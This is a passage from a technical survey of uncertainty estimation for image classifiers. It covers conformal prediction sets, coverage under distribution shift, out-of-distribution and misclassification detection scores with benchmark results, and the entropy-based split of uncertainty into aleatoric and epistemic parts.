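| 2 to 3 | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| 4 to 6 | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| 7 to 10 | 93% | 93% | 71% |
| 11 to 100 | 94% | 93% | 59% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 97% | 90% | no such sets |

A heavy penalty shortens the sets for hard images, so those sets miss the true label more often, while extra coverage on easy images keeps average coverage at 90%. A light penalty makes coverage most even across easy and hard images, but the sets are longer, averaging about seven classes at $\lambda = 0.001$.

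Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, argue that softmax probabilities are a poor basis for any of these scores. They show two CIFAR-100 images that a 56-layer network classified with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The first answer was right. For the second image, the true class was only 27th on the network's list. What separated the two images was the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 14, 12 and 10, but the negative free energy,

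$$-F(x) = \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

is 4.14 for the first set of logits and 14.14 for the second. For the two CIFAR-100 images it was 32.49 and 14.08.

Their method multiplies each score by a smooth, increasing function of $-F(x)$. High values of $-F(x)$ make the scores larger, so fewer wrong classes fall below the threshold and the set shrinks, while low values let more classes in. On ImageNet with a 50-layer network, this cut the average APS set from 39.1 to 32.9 classes at a 1% error rate and from 4.0 to 3.8 at 5%. At 10% the sets grew slightly, from 1.60 to 1.66, so the energy matters mainly when the user requires very high coverage. The method helped more when some classes had few training images. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, APS sets shrank from 8.4 to 7.4 classes at a 10% error rate.

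The plain APS sets in this study were far smaller than the 12.3 classes that Angelopoulos and colleagues reported for a 50-layer network at the same error rate. How much the tail inflates APS sets therefore seems to depend heavily on the network and its temperature.

### Coverage for whom?

The conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. Conditional coverage would require 90% for every possible input, which no method can guarantee without assumptions about the data.

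For image classification, Angelopoulos and colleagues doubt that conditional coverage is the right goal. To get exactly 90% coverage on each image, a classifier that knew every label would have to return the right label 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. They prefer to aim for the target coverage at every set size, as in the table above.

A developer can achieve coverage for known groups by splitting the calibration set by group and computing a separate threshold for each. To cover each class equally, the procedure tests every candidate label against the threshold for that label, since the true class of a new image is unknown. Separate thresholds require more calibration data. At a 10% error rate, a group needs at least nine calibration images, because with eight the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, and the prediction set must then include every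 label to guarantee coverage. At a 1% error rate the minimum is 99, and a stable threshold takes many more.

Moayedikia uses this approach for systems with several sensors. When a sensor fails, the new inputs no longer resemble a calibration set in which every sensor worked, so a single threshold loses its guarantee. Using a separate threshold for each combination of working sensors restores the guarantee. Four sensors have 15 such combinations, and each needs its own calibration scores.

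### Conformal prediction when the data shift

A distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If fog raises the scores of the true labels so that only 70% of them stay below the old threshold, coverage drops to 70%, and the procedure does not detect the drop. Recalibrating on labelled images from the new distribution solves the problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated ResNet-152 on 5,000 images from ImageNet-V2 and tested it on other ImageNet-V2 images. Coverage was 90%, although the average RAPS set had 5.69 classes instead of 2.11.

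If new labels are unavailable, a developer can reweight the old labeled examples. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed this in 2019 for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. Suppose 20% of the calibration images are foggy, but half of the images in use will be. Each foggy image then gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each clear one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The threshold is roughly the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. The developer must know or estimate these ratios, and the calibration set must include every kind of image that will occur, because reweighting cannot correct for foggy images if the set contains none.

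*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) also uses a weighted threshold, but the developer fixes the weights in advance, for example by giving recent examples more weight. The method doesn't assume a particular kind of shift, but its guarantee is weaker. Coverage can fall short of the target by an amount that depends on how much the heavily weighted examples differ from the new one, and the developer usually can't measure that amount.

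Online methods adjust the sets as results come in. Gibbs and Candès proposed a simple rule in 2021. After each prediction, it updates a working error rate $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.100 to 0.091, which enlarges the next set. A hit raises it to 0.101. Nine hits and one miss cancel out.

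If the working rate falls to zero, the set contains every label and cannot miss the correct one, so the rate rises again. If the rate reaches 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. The working rate therefore stays in a narrow range, which forces the share of misses toward 10% however the data change. With these settings, the share is within 1 percentage point of the target after 10,000 predictions.

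The rule needs no assumption about the shift, but it does need the true label after each prediction. That suits a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand better than a scan whose diagnosis takes months to confirm. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. A method that returned every label 90% of the time and no label otherwise would satisfy it, and a real system could satisfy it while missing often on foggy days and rarely on clear ones.

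### Strange inputs

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction do not detect unfamiliar inputs. The developer fits the temperature or threshold on familiar images, and both methods then work from the network's logits, so they cannot undo feature collapse. If a hyena has the same features as a dog, it gets the same confidence as the dog at any given temperature and, apart from random tie-breaking, the same prediction set. If "hyena" is not one of the classes, no prediction set can contain the right answer.

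A large set could still serve as a warning. Akhavan Attar and colleagues calibrated a network on CIFAR-100, which mostly shows single objects and animals, and then gave it photographs of places. At a 10% error rate, the average set sizes were:

| Score | CIFAR-100 | Photographs of places |
|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.17 | 6.18 |
| APS with energy | 3.16 | 86.76 |
| RAPS | 3.13 | 3.70 |
| RAPS with energy | 3.13 | 5.53 |

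The prediction sets from plain RAPS barely changed, since its penalty keeps them small for any image. APS with energy returned 87 of the 100 classes on average, which is effectively no prediction. Most of this signal of uncertainty came from the energy rather than the conformal step.

Energy is not a dependable measure of familiarity either. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes the energy but not the usual training loss, so ordinary training doesn't force unfamiliar images to have small logits. An unfamiliar image with large logits will still get a small prediction set. A conformal threshold can limit how often a detector flags familiar inputs by mistake, but the detector will detect unfamiliar ones only if its score already separates the two.

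## Rejecting doubtful and unfamiliar images

A vision system may decline to classify an image for two reasons. In selective prediction, it declines images of known classes that it would probably misclassify, such as a husky that looks like a malamute. In out-of-distribution detection, it flags images that belong to none of its classes, such as a hyena when the classes are all dog breeds. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the largest softmax probability for both decisions, because it tends to be higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified or unfamiliar ones.

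### Why one score may not serve both decisions

Suppose a classifier has four classes: husky, malamute, cat and bus. A photograph of a husky produces logits of 8, 7, 0 and 0. A photograph of a hyena produces logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0, a weak match with "husky" and none with the rest.

| Score | Husky | Hyena |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| The same at a temperature of 10 | 0.357 | 0.332 |
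| Energy score, $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | 8.31 | 4.05 |

Softmax confidence is low for the husky, which really might be a malamute, but it lets the hyena through. The energy score singles out the hyena and ranks the husky as the safer picture, although its label is more doubtful. The two scores differ by a simple identity:

$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Confidence therefore subtracts exactly what the energy score measures.

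The usual detection test adds to the conflict by counting every image of a known class as one to accept, even if the classifier gets it wrong. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) argues that this penalizes a score for being low on misclassified images, even though rejecting those images would make the system safer.

Training choices can also help one decision and hurt the other. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another and mixes their labels. Compared with ordinary training, CutMix slightly raised accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to detect as unfamiliar, but it made the network's confidence less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones on CIFAR-100.

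### Scores from a finished classifier

Post-hoc scores need no retraining, which makes them cheap to try. ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, starts with a high temperature. When $T$ is large, the top probability is approximately

$$\max_k p_k \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

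where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. The ranking then depends on how far the top logit exceeds the average, and no longer mainly on its lead over the nearest rival. This is why the husky overtakes the hyena in the second row of the table. ODIN next shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, and scores the altered image. Familiar images tend to gain more from the shift. For a CIFAR-10 network that accepted 95% of familiar images, Liang and colleagues reported that ODIN cut the share of Tiny ImageNet pictures accepted by mistake from 34.7% to 4.3%.

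The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features instead of its logits. The developer computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score of a new image with features $z$ is its squared distance to the nearest class:

$$M(z) = \min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary little. A displacement of 2 adds 1 to the score in a direction with variance 4, and 16 in a direction with variance 0.25. A relative version of the score subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, which reduces the effect of deviations unrelated to any class.

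Two newer methods, ReAct and ASH, alter the features before computing a score. ReAct caps unusually large values. ASH removes most of the small ones and adjusts the rest.

### Near and far tests

Some unfamiliar images are much harder to reject than others. *OpenOOD* (2022), a shared benchmark, separates near test sets, where only the kind of object changes, from far ones, where the style of the picture changes as well. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

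ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for this rule, so *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sorted the test sets for ImageNet into near and far groups by how well existing detectors did on them. The "near" label therefore partly reflects how hard a set was for the detectors of 2023. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 pictures from 980 related categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked pictures. The far group contains iNaturalist (wild plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O.

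The table gives AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues, with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Softmax after temperature scaling | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.771 | 0.876 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
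| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

Of the scores in the table, ASH performs best on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10. Its large gain on ImageNet is limited to far images; on near images, its AUROC is only 0.022 higher than that of plain softmax confidence. Changing the training improved near-image detection more. AugMix, which trains on randomly distorted copies of each image, raised ASH's AUROC to 0.822, the highest that Zhang and colleagues recorded for near images.

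ASH and ReAct lost much of their advantage on transformers, so they seem to rely on something specific to convolutional networks. In general, transformers detected unfamiliar images no better than the 50-layer network, although their ImageNet accuracy was about five percentage points higher.

Large-scale pretraining helped. Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers with the same transformer architecture. The first was trained only on labelled ImageNet images. The second, DINOv2, had learned from a much larger collection of unlabelled images, and only its final linear layer used the ImageNet labels. DINOv2 beat the first classifier on every test of detecting unfamiliar images. CLIP, which had no ImageNet training, was substantially better than the first classifier at detecting images very different from ImageNet's, but its results on more similar images were mixed.

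In these results, a model pretrained on a huge collection has probably already seen many of the "unfamiliar" objects, so the test measures whether it can tell that an object is not on its list of classes. That is useful to know, but it is not the same as recognizing something new.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the images to accept included corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near images and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far ones, because many detectors flag a blurred dog as unknown. They count this as a fault, since a person would still call it a dog. But the network correctly classified only 54% of the images it was supposed to accept, so rejecting many of them was right by the standard of *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*.

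### Declining doubtful predictions

Plain softmax confidence is very hard to beat for selective prediction. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared methods from several research communities and found that none outperformed it across a range of realistic causes of failure. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found the same for many kinds of medical images, and concluded that neither out-of-distribution detection nor calibration results reliably predict how well a score detects misclassifications.

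Some reported improvements on the softmax baseline may come from rounding. In the common 32-bit number format, the softmax gives a confidence of exactly 1 whether the top logit leads by 18 or 25, so the most confident answers can't be ranked against each other. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommends 64-bit numbers or temperature scaling before the softmax.

A deployed system must reject both doubtful and unfamiliar images from the same stream. Li and colleagues mixed ImageNet pictures with unfamiliar ones and counted an accepted prediction as an error if it was wrong or if the image belonged to no known class. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve for a transformer classifier (lower is better).

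| Score | With near images | With far images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| ODIN | 0.322 | 0.192 |
| Energy | 0.356 | 0.214 |
| Mahalanobis and softmax, separate thresholds | 0.226 | 0.077 |

Energy and ODIN beat softmax confidence on far images in the OpenOOD table, but here they have about twice its area, because each misclassified image that they rank as familiar increases the area. Using two thresholds, one per decision, did better than any single score in the table. Part of that gain is automatic, because Li and colleagues chose the best pair of thresholds on the test images themselves. Adding a second threshold this way can never worsen the result, since it can always be set low enough to reject nothing.

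*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022) applied selective prediction to prostate cancer, training a system on 7,788 digitized biopsies from 1,192 men and testing it on 3,059 from another 676. Conformal prediction can be used for referral, with a pathologist reviewing any biopsy whose prediction set contains both "cancer" and "benign". With this method, one in 794 predictions about the presence of cancer was wrong (0.1%), compared with 14 errors (2%) without it. Reducing the errors from 14 to one by setting biopsies aside at random would have meant setting aside about 93% of them. A hospital would still have to weigh the 13 avoided errors against the number of biopsies referred to pathologists.

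### The *probly* benchmark

In *probly*, Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods with an ordinary network on rejecting doubtful images and detecting unfamiliar ones. They used a 50-layer network on ImageNet, with three training runs per method. For selective prediction, they ranked images by total uncertainty and measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the accuracy averaged over all rejection rates. For detection, they used each method's epistemic uncertainty where available. The near sets of unfamiliar images were SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets were iNaturalist and Textures.

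Several entries are credal methods, which represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions. If ten networks give "cat" probabilities between 0.3 and 0.9, a credal method can keep the whole range, whereas an ensemble would average them. The epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest.

| Method | How it works | Selective prediction | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
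|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | one softmax output | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | one divisor for all logits | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Vector scaling | a factor and an offset per class | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.738 |
| Label smoothing | trains on softened labels | 0.905 | 0.778 | 0.777 |
| Label relaxation | trains on sets of acceptable labels | 0.927 | 0.780 | 0.777 |
| Deep ensemble | ten networks | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
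| BatchEnsemble | ten members, shared weights | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| SubEnsemble | ten last layers, shared trunk | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | zeroes random units | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| DropConnect | zeroes random weights | 0.919 | 0.765 | 0.773 |
| Variational network | a Gaussian per weight | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Variational last layer | Gaussians in the last layer only | 0.917 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
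| Laplace | a Gaussian around trained weights | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| SNGP | distance-aware output layer | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | density of the features | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| HetNet | random noise in the logits | 0.918 | 0.781 | 0.778 |
| Evidential network | Dirichlet output | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | Dirichlet output from densities | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
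| Credal wrapper | range of the deep ensemble's outputs | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal ensembling | all mixtures of ten outputs | 0.931 | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Credal Bayesian network | ten variational networks, different priors | 0.934 | 0.800 | 0.823 |
| Credal relative likelihood | ten networks, stopped at set levels of fit | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Credal Net | one network with a credal output | 0.921 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
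| Efficient credal prediction | bounds around one network's output | 0.860 | 0.644 | 0.678 |

Only six methods beat the ordinary network at selective prediction, and the best, the deep ensemble, lowered the average error from 7.3% to 6.5%. Some of that improvement must come from the ensemble's better accuracy, not from a better ranking. Ensemble-based methods needed about 25 hours of training on one processor, while single models needed about three.

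On far images, the deep ensemble and the four credal methods built on several networks scored between 0.820 and 0.828, and the ordinary network scored clearly lower. Laplace matched the ensemble and credal methods with a single trained network. On near images, the deep ensemble led by only 0.006.

Temperature scaling requires almost no extra computation, yet it closes 59% of the gap to the deep ensemble on far images and outperforms it on near ones. However, it worsens selective prediction, from 0.927 to 0.914. It keeps the same answers but changes their order by confidence, and the new order is better for rejecting unfamiliar images but worse for rejecting doubtful ones. Results for Laplace are similarly split.

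Evidential methods did badly at both tasks. The posterior network was barely better than guessing at detection, and the plain evidential network scored below the ordinary network in all three columns. SNGP also scored below the ordinary network in all three. DDU's results depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 it matched the deep ensemble at detection (0.899 near and 0.935 far, against 0.901 and 0.928), which is consistent with Gillis and Trappenberg placing it in the top tier. On ImageNet its near AUROC was almost 0.10 below the ordinary network's.

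Detection depended on the formula for computing uncertainty as well as on the networks. The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so its advantage in detection (0.800 against 0.783 on near images) comes entirely from the formula. Hofman and colleagues replaced the entropy-based measure of disagreement with one that is zero whenever all members predict the same class. This lowered the deep ensemble's AUROC on NINCO from 0.849 to 0.780 and BatchEnsemble's from 0.818 to 0.550, but selective prediction hardly changed for most methods.

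Averaging over test sets hides large differences between them. The deep ensemble's near score is an average of 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO. Its NINCO score is higher than its score on either far set (0.825 on Textures and 0.815 on iNaturalist), so "near" and "far" are rough labels for ImageNet.

Two features of the benchmark's design limit what can be concluded from the ranking. The members of the ImageNet ensemble all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in further training, so an ensemble with separate random starts might have done better. The benchmark also left out energy, ReAct and ASH. In the OpenOOD results, a 50-layer ImageNet network with ASH reached 0.957 on far images, and even plain softmax confidence reached 0.852, above every method in *probly*. The figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenOOD includes a third far set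 and Hofman and colleagues trained their network further. Still, a developer who only needs to catch very unfamiliar images should try a post-hoc score, which takes little compute, before training ten networks.

### Outliers nobody tuned for

Developers need examples of unfamiliar images to choose most detectors' settings, such as ODIN's temperature or the share of values that ASH removes. But the images that later cause trouble may differ from these examples. In *Are all outliers alike?*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) sorted outliers by the source of the uncertainty and showed that different detectors miss different types. They proposed combining several signals in one detector.

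The history of ODIN supports the objection. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original work on ODIN and on the Mahalanobis score used test images to choose settings. Two of ODIN's test sets also contained obvious image artifacts that made detection trivial. With separate tuning images and cleaner test sets, ODIN did worse than plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10. OpenOOD uses different image categories for tuning and testing. For ImageNet, however, the tuning images come from the same collection as one of the far test sets, so its results may still overstate the performance of methods with many settings.

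The results of training on known outliers show the same dependence. Outlier exposure trains a network to assign equal probability to every class when shown a set of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, with training outliers that resembled one of the near test sets, it raised the near AUROC from 0.803 to 0.883. The far AUROC rose only from 0.778 to 0.814, which was still below the 0.829 that relative Mahalanobis achieved without any training outliers. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, outlier exposure raised the near AUROC from 0.833 to 0.848 but lowered the far AUROC from 0.901 to 0.890.

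Thresholds chosen on one set of outliers also transfer poorly to another. Li and colleagues set two thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier, one on softmax confidence and one on ReAct, using CIFAR-10 pictures as the outliers. They then tested the system with handwritten digits as the outliers. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of known-class images that the system accepts and classifies correctly (100 is perfect). The system scored 26.0, while the best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9. The confidence threshold chosen on CIFAR-10 was 0.927, and the best one for the digits was 0.371, so the system was refusing many correct answers for no benefit. Using both thresholds still scored slightly higher than using softmax confidence alone (24.4) or ReAct alone (24.9).

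## Separating noise in the data from ignorance in the model

The last section showed that ambiguous images and unfamiliar images need different scores. An ensemble seems to provide both from one set of predictions, since uncertainty shared by all its members suggests an ambiguous image, while disagreement between them suggests an unfamiliar one. The standard decomposition measures shared uncertainty and disagreement separately.

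### Splitting the entropy

Let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be the predictions of $N$ ensemble members or posterior samples for one input, $\bar{p}$ their average and $H$ the entropy. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic part $I$ is the difference between the other two terms. It is also the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of member, which is the average amount by which uncertainty about the class would fall if we learned which member to believe. With base-2 logarithms, these quantities are measured in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit.

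| Members' predictions | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first row resembles the hyena and the second resembles the blurred digit. Even in the first row, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain if we knew which member to trust, because each member's own prediction is uncertain.

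The split is mathematically exact, but calling its two parts data noise and model ignorance is an interpretation. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. The formula uses only the members' predictions, so it provides no test of whether their average entropy matches the real noise.

For regression, where a network predicts a number, variance replaces entropy. If member $i$ predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$, the total variance is

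$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

Suppose two networks estimate a person's age from a photograph as 30 and 40, each with a noise variance of 16. The aleatoric part is 16, the epistemic part is 25 and the total is 41. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) show that the entropy and variance versions of this decomposition are the same identity under different scoring rules. The logarithmic score gives entropies and squared error gives variances.

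Another family of measures compares the members with each other instead of with their average. The expected pairwise divergence averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence over pairs of members. For two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it is 2.5 bits. If their predictions become more certain, at (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), it rises to 6.5 bits, while the mutual information rises only from 0.53 to 0.92 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members, which is 1 bit for two, so it is a poor measure of how strongly two confident networks disagree.

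The pairwise measure has the opposite weakness, because it becomes infinite as soon as one member assigns zero probability to a class and another does not. In an example from Alamri and colleagues, two members assign class probabilities of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Their mutual information is only 0.19 bits, but their pairwise divergence is infinite.

### The two parts move together

If the estimates of data noise and model ignorance measured different things, some images should score high on one and low on the other. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods. For the 12 that produce a set of predictions to decompose, they computed the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if both put the test images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods on ImageNet,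 and at least 0.93 for 11 of them on CIFAR-10.

Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is legitimate, because ImageNet contains fewer training examples of ambiguous images than of clear ones, so a model should have higher epistemic uncertainty about the ambiguous ones. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation by comparing the models' epistemic uncertainty, under a related decomposition, with the disagreement among human annotators. It was at most 0.45, far below the correlations the methods produced.

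The epistemic and aleatoric parts were also poor measures of what they are named for. To test epistemic uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues measured how well each method separated ordinary ImageNet pictures from mildly corrupted ones. The best score from an ensemble was often not a measure of disagreement among its members. The shallow ensemble, which puts several output layers on one shared network, was the best of the 12 methods when they used its most favourable score, but only matched an ordinary network when they used its epistemic part. To test aleatoric uncertainty, they compared each method's scores with annotators' disagreement, and almost every method had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46.

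They suggest dropping the formula and measuring each kind of uncertainty with a different method, an idea DDU also uses. When they measured unfamiliarity with the Mahalanobis distance and ambiguity with the softmax entropy, the two had a rank correlation of only 0.15. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the Mahalanobis detector had trained on the same corruptions used in the test, at the same strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next strength up. A low correlation is also easy to get, since random numbers would have an even lower one.

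All these networks had finished training on a large dataset, so they may have had little ignorance left to detect. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that networks trained on small amounts of data might behave differently.

### Why disagreement shrinks in larger networks

Disagreement between models can disappear even though none of them has learned anything new. If two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and two predict (0.1, 0.9), the ensemble of four has 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose each network of the first kind is then paired with one of the second, and each pair is treated as a single model that averages their predictions. Both pairs predict (0.5, 0.5), so they agree, and the formula counts the entire bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. The epistemic uncertainty remains, but the disagreement is now within each pair, so comparing the pairs does not detect it.

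*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proves that, in general, each group's prediction approaches the same overall average as the groups grow, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero. Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them into groups of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12. As the groups got larger, the mutual information on photographs of house numbers fell, and the AUROC for recognizing those photographs also declined slowly.

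Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network already works like an ensemble, which he calls implicit ensembling. Its layers average over many units, so differences between its internal components may cancel before they reach the output. If he is right, each member of an ensemble of wide networks is itself an ensemble, and the members will agree too much.

Kirsch's evidence is suggestive. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST, making the networks wider reduced the mutual information on familiar digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy hardly changed. He then learned ten masks for one of the widest networks, each keeping a different subset of its weights. The ten masked networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained ones, so one network can contain varied predictors. But their averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the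 original network's softmax entropy. Results from splitting up large pretrained vision models were mixed. Kirsch says that recovering varied sub-models doesn't prove that internal averaging causes the drop in mutual information.

Small epistemic values are also subject to a purely geometric constraint, which Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) derived in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. If five ensemble members are each completely certain, the aleatoric part is zero. The epistemic part is also zero if they all agree, but the smallest possible disagreement, four against one, gives 0.72 bits. A value in between requires at least one member to be uncertain, which adds to the aleatoric part.

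Consider $N-1$ certain members and one that gives two classes the probabilities $1-s$ and $s$. The aleatoric part is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[(1-s)\log(1-s) + s\log s\bigr] \le \frac{\log 2}{N}$$

or at most $1/N$ bits. Varying $s$ traces a curve in the plane of aleatoric and epistemic values, and the claim is that ensembles cannot get beyond these curves. Suppose an ensemble's averaged prediction is 0.98 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog", a total uncertainty of 0.141 bits. With only these two classes, the limits are:

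| Members | Smallest aleatoric part | Largest epistemic part | Largest epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.020 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.094 | 0.048 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.069 | 49% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.141 | 100% |

In the last row, 49 members are certain of "cat" and one is certain of "dog". Five members cannot produce the same average if each is certain of one class. So when a small ensemble is confident, most of its remaining uncertainty has to count as aleatoric, whether or not it comes from noise in the data.

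Christensen and colleagues proved the bound of $\log(2)/N$ for these curves with any number of classes. The claim that the curves mark the limits of what an ensemble can produce is proved only for two classes. For more classes it is a conjecture, which their simulations and trained networks support.

They also trained ensembles and dropout networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, leaving out three classes of each to serve as unfamiliar images. The networks were EfficientNets with 4 million to 41 million weights. Larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting the unfamiliar classes. Both parts of the uncertainty shrank as the networks grew, and the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20%. Aleatoric uncertainty often detected the unfamiliar classes better than epistemic uncertainty did, even though epistemic uncertainty is the part meant to reflect what the model hasn't learned.

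Adding networks to the ensemble raised the epistemic share, but this is partly a statistical artifact. A small ensemble underestimates the disagreement among all the networks that training could produce, much as a small sample underestimates a variance. After a standard correction, once the ensemble had at least as many networks as there were classes, the average epistemic part stayed mostly flat as more were added.

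Neither explanation is complete. The geometric limit is only an upper bound. It matters because larger networks are more confident, but it doesn't explain why they are. Implicit ensembling alone would move uncertainty from the epistemic part to the aleatoric part and leave the total unchanged, but both parts fell in the EfficientNets, so growing confidence must account for some of the change.

The harm from this shrinkage depends on how disagreement is used. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, detection of clothing images improved slightly with width even as disagreement fell, because the images kept their ranking. He cites a study by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection on CIFAR-10 got significantly worse with width. Problems are more certain for a developer who sets a fixed threshold on disagreement, because a threshold tuned on a small network will flag too few images on a larger one.

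### A test with known answers

Annotators' disagreement is a proxy for noise in the data, and the detection of unfamiliar images is a proxy for the model's ignorance. A method might estimate ignorance perfectly and still be poor at detecting unfamiliar images, so a bad result doesn't show whether the estimate or the proxy is at fault. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoided this problem by building data for which they knew the true uncertainty.

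They started from 13 real tables of measurements, kept the inputs and replaced the outcomes. For each task they drew a function at random from a known distribution, used it to generate new outcomes and added noise of known size. Because they knew that distribution, they could work out the reference posterior, the distribution over functions that remain plausible given the training sample. Combining the 13 tables with three kinds of function, four kinds of noise and two patterns of missing data gave 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds.

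The true aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of the added noise. For the epistemic uncertainty at an input $x$, let $f$ be a function drawn from the reference posterior, $\bar{f}$ the average of such functions and $\hat{y}$ the trained model's prediction. Wizgall and colleagues use the expected squared error of the prediction, noise excluded:

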